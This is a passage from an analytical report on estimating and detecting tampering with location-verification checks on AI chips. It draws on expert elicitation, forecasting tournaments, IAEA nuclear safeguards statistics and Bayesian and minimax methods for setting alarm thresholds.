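For chip tampering, the expert who answered 1 in 10 may know about a secret method that the others don't, so a verifier should take that answer seriously and try to find out why it is high before choosing a formula. If it can't find out, it should report both averages.

### What forecasting tournaments add

Forecasting tournaments score people on large numbers of real events, so they can identify skill better than a single survey. AI systems now do nearly as well as the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports on a comparison that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran with questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

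AI forecasters could therefore be a cheap addition to a panel of human experts. A verifier could also weight them by their performance on seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to a group of language models and found it gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness. Its advantage was clearest when the group included unreliable models. The seed questions would need answers that don't exist yet, because a model may have seen published answers during training.

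Skill at forecasting questions that resolve within months may not carry over to tampering. Forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, but a successful tamperer may never be discovered. Short tournaments are also a poor test of very small probability estimates. If 300 independent events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, there is a 74% chance that none will, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, that rises to 97%. The results could therefore easily fail to show that a forecaster's estimates were ten times too high or too low.

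Disagreements about small probabilities can persist even after long debate, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. For months, 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 80 subject experts made forecasts and debated them. At the end, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the AI experts. In a 2025 follow-up, the institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on questions that had since resolved, so it was still unclear from their short-term records which long-term estimate was better.

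### A question set for chip tampering

A manageable panel of 24 people could have six engineers who have attacked or defended chip security, six investigators or former inspectors, six people who have run data centres or bought chips abroad, and six experienced forecasters with no professional stake in the answer. Everyone would disclose their financial interests, and no organisation would have more than two members. Officials with access to secret information could answer the same questions in a separate panel, and their agency could publish only the pooled result.

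Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a study of this size, in the same format as the main questions. They prefer questions about future results in the same field, followed by past results in that field or future results in a related one. Five suitable questions are:

| Seed question | What it tests | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the next joint European roadside check, how many of every 1,000 trucks will have a manipulated tachograph? | Tampering by owners | Inspectors' results |
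| In the next quarter, how many of every 10,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence will fail an integrity check for any reason? | Failed checks, including faults | Nvidia, if it agrees to share them |
| In a blind trial, how many of every 100 altered chips will inspectors identify? | Detection | The verifier's own trial |
| How many people will US prosecutors newly charge with diverting AI chips in the next six months? | Known smuggling | Court records |
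| How many states will miss the next deadline for annual chemical weapons declarations? | Late paperwork | OPCW |

The other questions should cover different countries and industries. Ten questions about smuggling through different Asian ports would provide much less information than ten unrelated questions, because the same change in Chinese demand could affect smuggling through all the ports.

The main questions use the operator-year rate and begin with 2028, which would be the first full year of mandatory checks if the Chip Security Act became law this month and the Commerce Department met its deadline. Each expert would first read this description: "Imagine 1,000 companies outside the United States. Each holds at least 500 data-centre AI chips that must answer a timed location check. Tampering means deliberately disabling, altering or deceiving that check. Breakdowns, late reports and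 chips kept entirely offline do not count." The three questions are:

1. "Suppose nobody sells a method of defeating the check. How many of the 1,000 companies will tamper with at least one chip during 2028, whether or not anyone finds out?"
2. "Suppose instead that a reliable method is on sale throughout 2028 for less than $1,000 per chip. How many of the 1,000 companies will tamper with at least one chip during 2028?"
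3. "Of the companies that tamper in the situation described in question 1, what percentage will a government, court or chip maker publicly identify by the end of 2030?"

As with the seed questions, the expert would give a low, middle and high figure for each question, and a short explanation. The instructions would allow fractions, so an expert could answer 0.1 to mean 1 company in 10,000. Two people outside the panel should try the questions first, since a misunderstanding about what counts as tampering could change the answers more than any choice of weights.

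The experts would then discuss their anonymous answers and revise them in private. If several had calibration scores above 0.05, the analyst could use performance weights and publish the equally weighted result alongside the performance-weighted one. If nobody did, equal weights would be safer, since Hanea and Nane report that they seem to work much better when a whole panel is poorly calibrated.

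The third question makes the first one partly testable. Suppose the panel expects 5 of the 1,000 companies to tamper and 20% of those to become publicly known. Among 2,000 real operators of this kind, we would then expect about two public cases from 2028. If ten appeared, the panel would have underestimated the tampering rate, the chance of exposure, or both. Random inspections could help show which.

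## Nuclear safeguards: setting alarms without a prior

Expert panels and historical cases can supply a prior, but the IAEA has set alarms for decades without one. Its inspectors look for diversion, the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use for weapons or unknown purposes. The agency chooses how often it will accept a false alarm and sets its thresholds to match, without estimating how likely each state is to divert material.

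### The IAEA's detection goals

A group of technical advisers proposed the IAEA's detection goals in 1977. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), they put numbers on four things: the amount of material that matters, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm. They did not put a number on the probability that a state would divert material.

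A "significant quantity" is roughly enough material for a state to be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives it as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The time limits for detection, or timeliness goals, depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. It also lists detection probabilities of 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high), with higher probabilities for material closer to use in a weapon. The glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitably small false alarm probability.

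Cochran considers these goals too lax. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, well within the one-month limit. Cochran also argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller.

### A worked example with 300 kg of plutonium

The operator of a plutonium plant measures what it holds at the start and end of a period, and everything that arrives or leaves in between. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between what the plant should have at the end and what the operator finds:

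MUF = starting inventory + increases − decreases − ending inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 50 kg of nuclear material, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 60 kg left, but the operator measures 55 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kg. At a site that only stores whole items, such as fuel rods, any MUF points to a problem. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, some MUF is normal because every measurement has some error.

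The IAEA's glossary gives an expected measurement error of 1% for plutonium reprocessing, expressed as a standard deviation (σ). For the 300 kg that pass through this plant, σ is 3 kg. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the MUF will exceed 2.33σ only 1% of the time. An inspector who accepts a 1% false alarm probability therefore sets the threshold at 2.33 × 3, or 7.0 kg, so a MUF of 5 kg raises no alarm.

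If the state has taken one significant quantity (8 kg), the possible values of the MUF centre on 8 kg instead of zero, and the MUF has a 63% chance of exceeding the 7.0 kg alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2σ would raise this detection probability to 75% but also raise the false alarm probability to 2.3%. Raising it to 3σ would cut the false alarm probability to 0.13% and the detection probability to 37%. With Cochran's smaller significant quantity of about 1 kg, the 7.0 kg threshold would detect a diversion of that size only 2.3% of the time.

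The same rule performs very differently at plants of other sizes:

| Plutonium processed between inventories | Measurement error (σ) | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 4.7 kg | 95% |
| 300 kg | 3 kg | 7.0 kg | 63% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 18.6 kg | 9% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 186 kg | 1.3% |

The 800 kg row matches Cochran's example of a pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, and some commercial plants are ten times larger. At a plant that large, an annual balance is barely more likely to raise an alarm after a diversion of 8 kg than when nothing is missing.

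Taking inventory more often helps, because less material passes through between measurements. But each test can also raise a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, give an 11% chance of at least one a year. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, so it doesn't depend on the material balance alone.

The advisers described their goals as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer, argued that the goals were reasonable performance criteria for large plutonium plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. On that view, safeguards with a 1.3% chance of detection fail, however well the inspectors control false alarms.

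### What the Neyman-Pearson approach optimises

The Neyman-Pearson approach fixes the false alarm probability and then makes detection as likely as possible. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best test for a given false alarm probability raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is above some threshold. In the plutonium example, a higher MUF always means a higher likelihood ratio, so a threshold on the MUF is the best test of that balance.

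The approach does not minimise the total harm from mistakes or make alarms reliable. If diversion occurs in 1 of every 1,000 balances like the one in the example, only about 6% of alarms will involve diversion. The IAEA therefore treats an alarm as a reason to investigate. It asks the state for an explanation and can measure the material again. Similarly, because someone may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, inspectors check the material behind it to determine whether diversion occurred.

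The calculated detection probability also depends on how a state cheats. An operator could remove plutonium and falsify the records to keep the MUF near zero. To catch this, inspectors remeasure a sample of items and compare their results with the operator's figures. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* warns that falsified data can make the distribution of the test statistics very different from a bell curve, which makes it harder to estimate how well an inspection plan works.

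### Why leave out the prior?

Equal treatment is one reason to set alarms without a prior. From the late 1980s, the IAEA's Safeguards Criteria set the frequency and intensity of inspections at declared sites by the type of plant and material. *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014) praised this system because states with the same legal obligations faced the same requirements, whatever their alliances or political systems, and described it as "by nature resistant to political or other extraneous considerations".

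A stated prior would also insult some states. If the IAEA put the chance of diversion at 5% for one state and 0.1% for another, the first would take it as an accusation, and both might sit on the board that oversees the agency. Even in its "acquisition path analysis" of how a state could get a bomb, the IAEA lists the technically plausible routes without judging whether the state intends to use them.

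A state could also exploit a low prior. If a good record led to fewer inspections, a state planning to cheat could build up a good record first. Iraq, for example, had a clean record until 1991.

In the Safeguards Criteria, the IAEA cautiously assumed that any state might have the hidden facilities needed to turn diverted material into a weapon. This assumption about capability was the same for all states and did not cover whether they wanted a weapon.

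Under the uniform rules, inspectors went where the nuclear material was, so states with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada, were inspected more than others, even if few people suspected them of wanting a bomb. The rules also focused inspections on declared sites. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* notes that this approach repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, although states abandoned the programmes, or others discovered them, before any produced a weapon.

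### The prior hidden in the threshold

Someone who wants to minimise the expected cost of mistakes can object that the IAEA's rule only hides the prior. Such a person should investigate when the odds of diversion, multiplied by the cost ratio, are greater than one. (The cost ratio is the cost of missing a diversion divided by the cost of a needless investigation.) The two sides balance exactly at the threshold, so:

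prior odds × cost ratio = 1 / likelihood ratio at the threshold

In the 300 kg example, the likelihood ratio for a MUF of *x* kg is e^((8*x* − 32)/9). At the threshold of 7.0 kg it is about 14, so the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a missed diversion to the harm from a needless investigation must equal 1/14. The implied prior is about 1 in 1,400 if a missed diversion is 100 times as harmful as a needless investigation, and about 1 in 140 if it is ten times as harmful.

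The implied prior also changes with the size of the plant:

| Plutonium processed between inventories | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Implied prior, cost ratio 10 | Implied prior, cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 3.7 | 2.6% | 0.27% |
| 300 kg | 14 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 800 kg | 6.2 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 8,000 kg | 1.3 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

With equal costs, a 1% false alarm probability is right for both the 300 kg plant and the 8,000 kg plant only if diversion is about 11 times as likely at the larger one. Nobody chose the rule for that reason. An inspector who thought diversion equally likely at both plants would do better with a different false alarm probability at each.

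The table doesn't show what anyone at the IAEA believes. An agency might choose 1% because it has enough staff to investigate that many alarms. It might also care more about deterrence than about the average harm from mistakes. In *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty model verification using statistics and non-cooperative game theory, in which each side chooses its best response to the other. In such a model, the probability of diversion results from the inspection rule, so the inspector doesn't have to supply it.

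In the earlier model of an operator's incentives, diversion pays under the 3σ threshold if the state's gain is more than 0.6 times its loss, and under the 2σ threshold only if the gain is more than about three times the loss. The inspector can choose between the thresholds by weighing the extra deterrence at 2σ against the extra false alarms. This doesn't require a prior, but it does require a judgement about the state's gains and losses, which may be as hard to estimate and as insulting to publish as a prior.

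### State-specific factors and the dispute with Russia

After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA began to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole. It had introduced the first inspection plan tailored to an individual state by 2001, and since 2004 it has called this approach the "state-level concept". By August 2014, 53 states had tailored plans. All 53 had accepted the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA had concluded that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. That conclusion allowed it to inspect some sites less often.

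The IAEA uses six "state-specific factors" to tailor the plans:

1. the state's safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about it
2. its nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
3. the technical capabilities of its own system for tracking nuclear material
4. whether the IAEA can use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring
5. how well the state and the IAEA cooperate
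6. the IAEA's past experience in the state

The first, fifth and sixth factors let a state's record affect how closely inspectors watch it. Reducing inspections after years of good evidence is close to what a verifier would do after lowering its prior, although none of these factors is a probability of diversion.

*Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012) describes resistance in 2012 to plans to extend the approach to more states. Lieberman (2012) lists Russia and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, among the objectors. That September, the IAEA's member states asked for a report. According to Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, the resulting report, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013), met a "decidedly vitriolic response", and some states began to question measures that had been in place since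 the early 1990s.

Russia mainly feared that the IAEA would use the factors to press some countries and reward the loyalty of others. Berdennikov called the fifth and sixth factors subjective because they depend on the opinions of IAEA staff, and objected that almost anything could count as a "related" technical capability. Russia also worried that other governments' intelligence services could pass on false allegations or use the inspectors to check their own leads. Berdennikov wanted the IAEA to disclose the origin of any outside information it used and defend the information's credibility before the board.

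The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states in 2014 and then published its supplementary document. There it replied that the list of six factors was complete, that each factor rested on facts, and that political considerations were excluded. To judge a state's cooperation, it would check, for example, whether the state sent its reports on time, let inspectors in and issued their visas. It also said that states with the same type of agreement would go through the same process, that none would acquire new obligations, and that the aim was not to shift inspections from one group of states to another. Berdennikov welcomed these assurances but considered the framework incomplete.

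Russia's concern about subjectivity is partly valid even if every input is a fact. Inspectors can count late reports, but someone has to decide how many extra inspections each one should trigger. The tailored plans are internal documents, so other states can't check whether the IAEA gives the same weight to the same behaviour everywhere. The IAEA's case is also strong, because ignoring a state's record would mean using scarce inspection time where years of evidence suggest it is least useful.

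According to the IAEA's glossary, all plans since 2014 have followed the approach in the two reports. But in 2025, Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations still had "serious concerns" and was waiting for a comprehensive report. In 2026, the mission said the tailored plans were "merely an experiment" until the board receives such a report and makes a decision. It also appealed to the presumption of innocence. That principle is a good reason not to punish a state on suspicion, but it can't mean a prior of zero, because under Bayes' rule no evidence could ever raise a probability of zero.

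### Using the approach for chips

A chip verifier could set its alarms the same way. Suppose it checks 10,000 chips a month and chooses a false alarm probability of 0.1%. It should expect about ten false alarms a month, whether operators have tampered with one chip or a hundred, so it can hire enough investigators to handle them without first estimating how common tampering is.

This works only if the false alarm probability is correct. If the verifier measured it on a fast network but the real chips are on congested ones, the true probability might be 1%, which would mean 100 false alarms a month. The IAEA estimates measurement errors from many past inspections, and a chip verifier could estimate its false alarm probability in a similar way, by physically inspecting a random sample of the chips that raise alarms. Because faults cluster, many false alarms would occasionally occur together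 even if the monthly average were correct.

The detection probability is harder to establish. Taking 8 kg of plutonium leaves 8 kg less to measure, even if the operator falsifies the records. But if an operator has extracted a chip's signing key, a check that relies only on signed reports may be no more likely to raise an alarm on a tampered chip than on an untampered one.

The verifier would also need its own version of the significant quantity, such as the number of chips that would make a forbidden training run possible. The number of chips to examine depends on this quantity. Suppose an operator has 5,000 chips and the verifier wants to detect tampering with 500 of them. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, the verifier would need to examine 3 chips for a 20% chance of detection, 7 for 50% and 23 for 90%, assuming examination of a tampered chip always reveals the tampering.

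Fairness would be an issue for chips too. In the smuggling section's illustration, 10% of buyers in Southeast Asia diverted chips each year, compared with 0.3% elsewhere. If tampering followed the same pattern, a verifier using regional priors would start with odds of tampering about 37 times higher for an honest Malaysian company than for an honest German one. Using the same alarm threshold for both would avoid this, but would lead to more investigations where tampering is rare. As a compromise, the verifier could let priors vary only with an operator's own conduct, such as missed inspections, and publish how much each kind of conduct counts.

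The verifier can use a uniform threshold to decide which chips to investigate, but not whether an alarm justifies cutting off an operator's supply. If the investigation is inconclusive, that decision still depends on how likely tampering was before the alarm.

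## A fleet of 100,000 chips: what an error in the prior costs

The smuggling, treaty and emissions-control cases each gave a tampering rate per operator-year. A verifier has to combine these rates into one prior and use it to set an alarm threshold. The prior will probably be wrong, so the verifier also needs to know how much harm the error would do.

### Pooling the cases

The table gives the three usable rates. The emissions rate is the one for periods when nobody sells a cheap method of tampering.

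| Case | Central rate per operator-year | Range | Allowance for poor fit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip smuggling | 0.2% | 0.01% to 2.5% | Factor of 2 | 42% |
| Arms control treaties | 1.1% | 0.07% to 8% | Factor of 10 | 19% |
| Emissions controls | 0.3% | 0.06% to 1.5% | Factor of 5 | 39% |

The incentive model's 0.2% gets no weight because it starts from the smuggling data, and including it would count that evidence twice. The Lugar survey and the IAEA's alarm rules gave no tampering rate.

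The allowance for poor fit is a judgment about how far the rate for chips could differ from the rate in each case, even if that case's rate were known exactly. Smuggling has the smallest allowance because it involves AI chips and the companies that buy them. Truck owners disabled a device they had to carry, which is what the verifier is worried about, but they are very different from data centre operators. Treaties have the largest allowance because they mostly concern states that hid things.

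The verifier can calculate the weights using base-10 logarithms, which turn factors into distances. If each range is a 90% interval, it is about 3.3 standard deviations wide. The top of the smuggling range is 250 times the bottom, a distance of 2.4, so the standard deviation is 0.73. The factor of 2 for poor fit adds a second standard deviation of 0.30. The two variances add up to 0.62. Each case's weight is proportional to one divided by its total variance.

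The weighted average of the logarithms corresponds to 0.32% per operator-year. Averaging the rates directly with the same weights gives 0.41%, so the choice of formula matters much less here than it did for the five experts' answers. The allowances don't matter much either. A verifier of a treaty between states might swap them, giving treaties a factor of 2 and smuggling a factor of 10, which would make the pooled rate 0.53%.

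The uncertainty is harder to pool because all three rates rely on similar guesses about undetected cheating and about how many cheaters would tamper. If the errors in the three cases were independent, the 90% interval would run from about 0.05% to 2%. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would widen it to between 0.02% and 5%.

Epoch AI had a similar problem when it combined its two smuggling estimates. It gave more weight to the diversion evidence because the indictments included specific quantities. Its method of averaging random draws also raised the combined median, because both distributions had long upper tails. Averaging logarithms avoids this, but the long tail still raises the mean of the pooled tampering rate to about 1.3%, compared with a median of 0.32%.

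The absence of reported tampering in Fleet Intelligence changes little. Even if detection was perfect, the chance of seeing no cases in 25 operator-years was 93% at a tampering rate of 0.3%, and 28% at a rate of 5%.

### From operators to chips

The example below rounds the mean rate to 1% per operator-year. The rate already accounts for how long tampering lasts, so the prior per chip is the rate times the share of chips a tampering operator alters. If that share is 1%, the prior is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

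None of the cases provides good evidence about the share of its chips a tampering operator would alter. Most truck owners have one truck, and the smuggling cases don't show what fraction a company would alter to deceive a location check. If a tampering operator altered all its chips, the prior would be 1 in 100. Combining this with the 90% interval for the operator-year rate gives priors from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 20. A verifier who settles on 1 in 10,000 could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100.

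The example fleet is the one used for Fleet Intelligence, with 50 operators holding 2,000 chips each. At these rates, ten of the 100,000 chips are tampered with on average, but tampering comes in clusters. There is a 61% chance that no operator is tampering and a 31% chance that exactly one is, in which case 20 chips are altered.

### Deriving the threshold

When the verifier receives evidence about a chip, it can investigate or do nothing. Let π be the prior and *R* the cost ratio, the cost of missing one tampered chip divided by the cost of one needless investigation. Correct decisions cost nothing in this example. Investigating is better when:

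probability of tampering given the evidence × *R* > probability of no tampering given the evidence

Dividing both sides by the probability of no tampering turns the left side into odds, so the condition is that the odds of tampering multiplied by *R* are greater than 1. By Bayes' rule, those odds are π/(1 − π) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The verifier should therefore investigate when:

likelihood ratio > (1 − π) / (π × *R*)

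With a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a cost ratio of 1,000, an investigation is justified when the likelihood ratio is greater than 9,999/1,000, or about 10. At that threshold the probability of tampering is only 0.1%, but missing a tampered chip is a thousand times as bad as a needless investigation.

Suppose the verifier combines its evidence about each chip, such as slow replies and failed integrity checks, into one tamper score. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for untampered chips and 4 for tampered ones. The likelihood ratio for a score of *x* is e^(4*x* − 8), which is about 10 when *x* is 2.58.

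In one round of checks, about 0.5% of the untampered chips score above 2.58, which causes 500 false alarms. About 7.7% of the tampered chips score below it, so the verifier misses 0.8 of the ten on average. Counting each needless investigation as one unit, the total cost is 1,272, with 500 from false alarms and 772 from missed tampering. A verifier using the Neyman-Pearson approach would choose the same threshold if it fixed the false alarm probability at 0.5%.

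### Ten times too low or ten times too high

The next table keeps the true prior at 1 in 10,000 and changes the prior that the verifier uses to set the threshold.

| Assumed prior | Threshold score | False alarms | Tampered chips missed, out of 10 | Total cost | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.73 | 10 | 3.9 | 3,934 | 3.1 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.15 | 81 | 2.0 | 2,061 | 1.6 times |
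| 1 in 10,000 | 2.58 | 500 | 0.8 | 1,272 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.00 | 2,276 | 0.2 | 2,504 | 2.0 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1.42 | 7,753 | 0.05 | 7,803 | 6.1 times |

The cost rises much more slowly than the error in the prior, because a tenfold error moves the threshold by only 0.58 points on a scale where the two groups are 4 points apart. Overestimating or underestimating the prior by a factor of two adds 6% or 7% to the cost.

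Greatly overestimating the prior costs more than greatly underestimating it. A verifier whose prior is far too low can at worst miss all ten tampered chips, at a cost of 10,000, while one whose prior is far too high could investigate all 99,990 untampered chips.

Ignoring every alarm would cost 10,000, which is more than even the verifier in the bottom row incurs. A rough prior therefore makes this check worthwhile. But the verifier in the bottom row has to carry out more than 7,700 needless investigations, and one without the staff for them would have to raise the threshold whatever its prior.

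### A weaker check

A real check may separate tampered chips from untampered ones less clearly, partly because an operator can choose how to tamper. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a rational violator will circumvent the part of a verification system where it is least likely to be caught, so the system detects violations about as well as its weakest part. A tamper score could therefore work badly against the method operators choose, even if it works well against an average one.

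Suppose that tampered chips score 2 on average instead of 4, and the verifier knows this. The likelihood ratio becomes e^(2*x* − 2), and the results are:

| Assumed prior | False alarms | Tampered chips missed, out of 10 | Total cost | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 9,930 | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 48 | 9.0 | 9,084 | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,573 | 5.6 | 7,174 | 1 |
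| 1 in 1,000 | 15,876 | 1.6 | 17,461 | 2.4 times |
| 1 in 100 | 56,205 | 0.2 | 56,360 | 7.9 times |

The lowest possible cost is now almost six times as high as before, even with the right prior. Improving a weak check would save more than correcting a hundredfold underestimate of the prior.

With a weak check, assuming too low a prior adds at most 40% to the loss, because even the best threshold misses more than half of the tampered chips. Assuming too high a prior is worse. A verifier who assumes 1 in 1,000, a tenfold overestimate, incurs a loss of 17,461, compared with 10,000 if it ignored every alarm or had no check at all.

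### A straight line and a curve

The tables keep the true prior fixed, but the verifier doesn't know what it is. Detection theory, the subject of Poor's textbook *An Introduction to Signal Detection and Estimation* (1994), has a standard way to show how the cost of a threshold changes with the true prior.

Once the verifier has chosen a threshold, the false alarm probability α and the probability β of missing a tampered chip are fixed. Neither depends on how many chips operators have altered. The average cost per chip is:

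(1 − π) × α + π × *R* × β

With α, β and *R* fixed, the cost is linear in the true prior π. For the threshold of 2.58, it is about 500 plus 77 for each tampered chip in the fleet. For the threshold of 2.00, it is about 2,276 plus 23 for each tampered chip. The higher threshold has the lower cost only when the fleet contains fewer than about 33 tampered chips.

The lowest possible cost, which the verifier reaches if it always knows the true prior and sets the threshold to match, is a curve. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) notes that each threshold's line is tangent to this curve at the prior for which the threshold is right, and lies above it everywhere else. Near the point of contact, the gap grows with the square of the error in the prior, so small errors add very little to the cost.

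*Lecture 2* (2016), a set of course notes from the Indian Institute of Science, compares two priors with a mixture of them to prove that the curve bends downwards. Suppose half the fleet has a prior of 1 in 100,000 and the other half has a prior of 1 in 1,000. A verifier that can't tell the halves apart must use one threshold for both. A verifier that can tell them apart never does worse, because it can use that same threshold for both or choose a better one for each half.

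### One number for an uncertain prior

A verifier will usually have a range of plausible priors rather than a single value. For one decision, it needs only the mean of that distribution. The cost of any threshold is a straight line in π, so its average over many possible values of π is the same as its cost at their mean, *m*:

expected cost per chip = (1 − *m*) × α + *m* × *R* × β

Howard (1988) makes this argument in *Uncertainty about Probability*, using failures at nuclear power plants as the example, and rejects the suggestion that analysts should use the median.

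The mean can be much larger than the median. Suppose the verifier's median is 1 in 10,000 and the base-10 logarithm of the prior follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of this lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(*s*²/2), where *s* is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. Here *s* is 2.30, so the mean is about 14 times the median, or about 1 in 710.

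Using the mean lowers the threshold from 2.58 to 1.91, which raises false alarms from 500 to about 2,800 but cuts the expected total cost from 11,400 to 5,400. If the true prior were 1 in 10,000, the verifier would have spent more than twice as much as necessary. But acting on 1 in 10,000 when the true prior is 1 in 100 adds 65,000 to the cost, whereas the reverse mistake adds only 6,500.

However, the mean depends heavily on the least certain part of the distribution. In this example, priors above 1 in 100 have a combined probability of only 2.3%, but they account for 62% of the mean. If the verifier could rule them out, the mean would fall from 14 times the median to 5.5 times. Finding out whether very high tampering rates are realistic is therefore more useful than refining the median.

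### Separate priors for different operators

If operators have different tampering rates, the verifier can reduce its costs by giving them different priors. In the fleet whose two halves have priors of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, a single threshold based on the mean prior costs about 3,200. Separate thresholds cost about 2,400, a quarter less.

*Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2013) studies this kind of grouping for a decision maker who can remember only a few categories, such as a referee who sorts players by how often they commit fouls. It uses the gap between the line and the curve to choose both the groups and the prior for each. In its examples, going from one category to two brings a very large improvement.

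The US government already sorts chip buyers into rough categories. Its licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries are based on a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", Martin reports. An executive at International Computer Concepts, which has honest customers in Malaysia, worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

Varshney and Varshney's model somewhat supports this concern. A decision maker with a limited number of categories does best by using more of them for the group it meets most often. It then makes more errors about the other group, even if both groups behave identically. A verifier that knew European operators individually but treated Southeast Asian ones as a single category would err in the same way. Learning more about each Southeast Asian operator would reduce these errors, and the verifier could still account for real differences in risk.

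### Rules for a verifier without a settled prior

A verifier may be unable to settle on a distribution for the prior, especially if several governments run it. It could then use a minimax rule, which chooses the threshold with the lowest worst-case cost. The cost of a threshold is a straight line in the prior, so it is highest at one end of the prior's range unless the line is flat. The minimax threshold makes the line flat by setting α equal to *R* × β.

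In the original example, where tampered chips score 4 on average, the minimax threshold is a score of 0.56. It flags about 29% of untampered chips and misses only 3 in 10,000 tampered ones. A verifier using this threshold acts as if 24% of chips were tampered with, because that is the prior at which the lowest achievable cost is highest. The total cost is about 28,850 whatever the true prior is. If the true prior is 1 in 10,000, that is almost three times the cost of ignoring every alarm.

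*Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) criticises minimax rules for this kind of pessimism and proposes minimising regret instead. Regret is the gap between the cost of the chosen rule and the lowest possible cost for the true prior. But the paper also shows that the two rules are the same when every correct decision has the same cost and the prior could be anything from 0 to 1. In the chip example, minimax regret would therefore also flag 29% of the untampered chips.

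Both rules become more useful if the verifier can put limits on the prior. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues extend minimax regret to this case, and *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* does the same for ordinary minimax. If the prior is known to lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the lowest possible cost rises with the prior throughout that range, so ordinary minimax uses 1 in 1,000.

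Under minimax regret, the largest gap between the verifier's cost and the best possible cost is at one end of the range or the other, so the rule sets the threshold that makes the two gaps equal. This gives a threshold of 2.28, which corresponds to a prior of about 1 in 3,100. At that threshold, the verifier's cost is at most 881 above the best possible anywhere in the range.

| Rule | Prior it acts on | Cost if the true prior is 1 in 100,000 | Cost if it is 1 in 10,000 | Cost if it is 1 in 1,000 |
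|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | The true prior | 279 | 1,272 | 4,548 |
| Middle of the range | 1 in 10,000 | 578 | 1,272 | 8,217 |
| Minimax regret in the range | 1 in 3,100 | 1,160 | 1,548 | 5,429 |
| Worst case in the range | 1 in 1,000 | 2,299 | 2,504 | 4,548 |
| Full minimax | About 1 in 4 | 28,850 | 28,850 | 28,850 |
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Minimax regret is a reasonable compromise. It costs much less than the worst-case rule if tampering is rare and only about a fifth more if tampering is common. It is also close to what a verifier would do if it spread priors evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, which gives a mean of about 1 in 4,700.

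The rule treats an extra cost of 881 as equally bad at both ends of the range, although it quadruples the cost at one end and adds only 19% at the other. A verifier that cared about proportions could instead minimise the largest ratio of its cost to the best possible cost. It would then act on a prior of about 1 in 11,500, and its cost would never exceed 1.9 times the best possible.

These guarantees hold only if the true prior is within the range. If it were 1 in 100, the minimax regret threshold for this range would cost 3.5 times as much as the best threshold. The pooled cases don't justify an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, because an operator that tampers might alter its whole fleet. The verifier would need to learn how operators tamper before relying on such a narrow range.

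### Errors in the cost ratio

The threshold depends on the prior odds multiplied by the cost ratio, so a tenfold error in either shifts it by the same amount. If the verifier should have used a cost ratio of 100 instead of 1,000, the right threshold is 3.15, the same as for a prior of 1 in 100,000. If the prior is ten times too high and the cost ratio ten times too low, the errors cancel and the threshold is almost exactly right.

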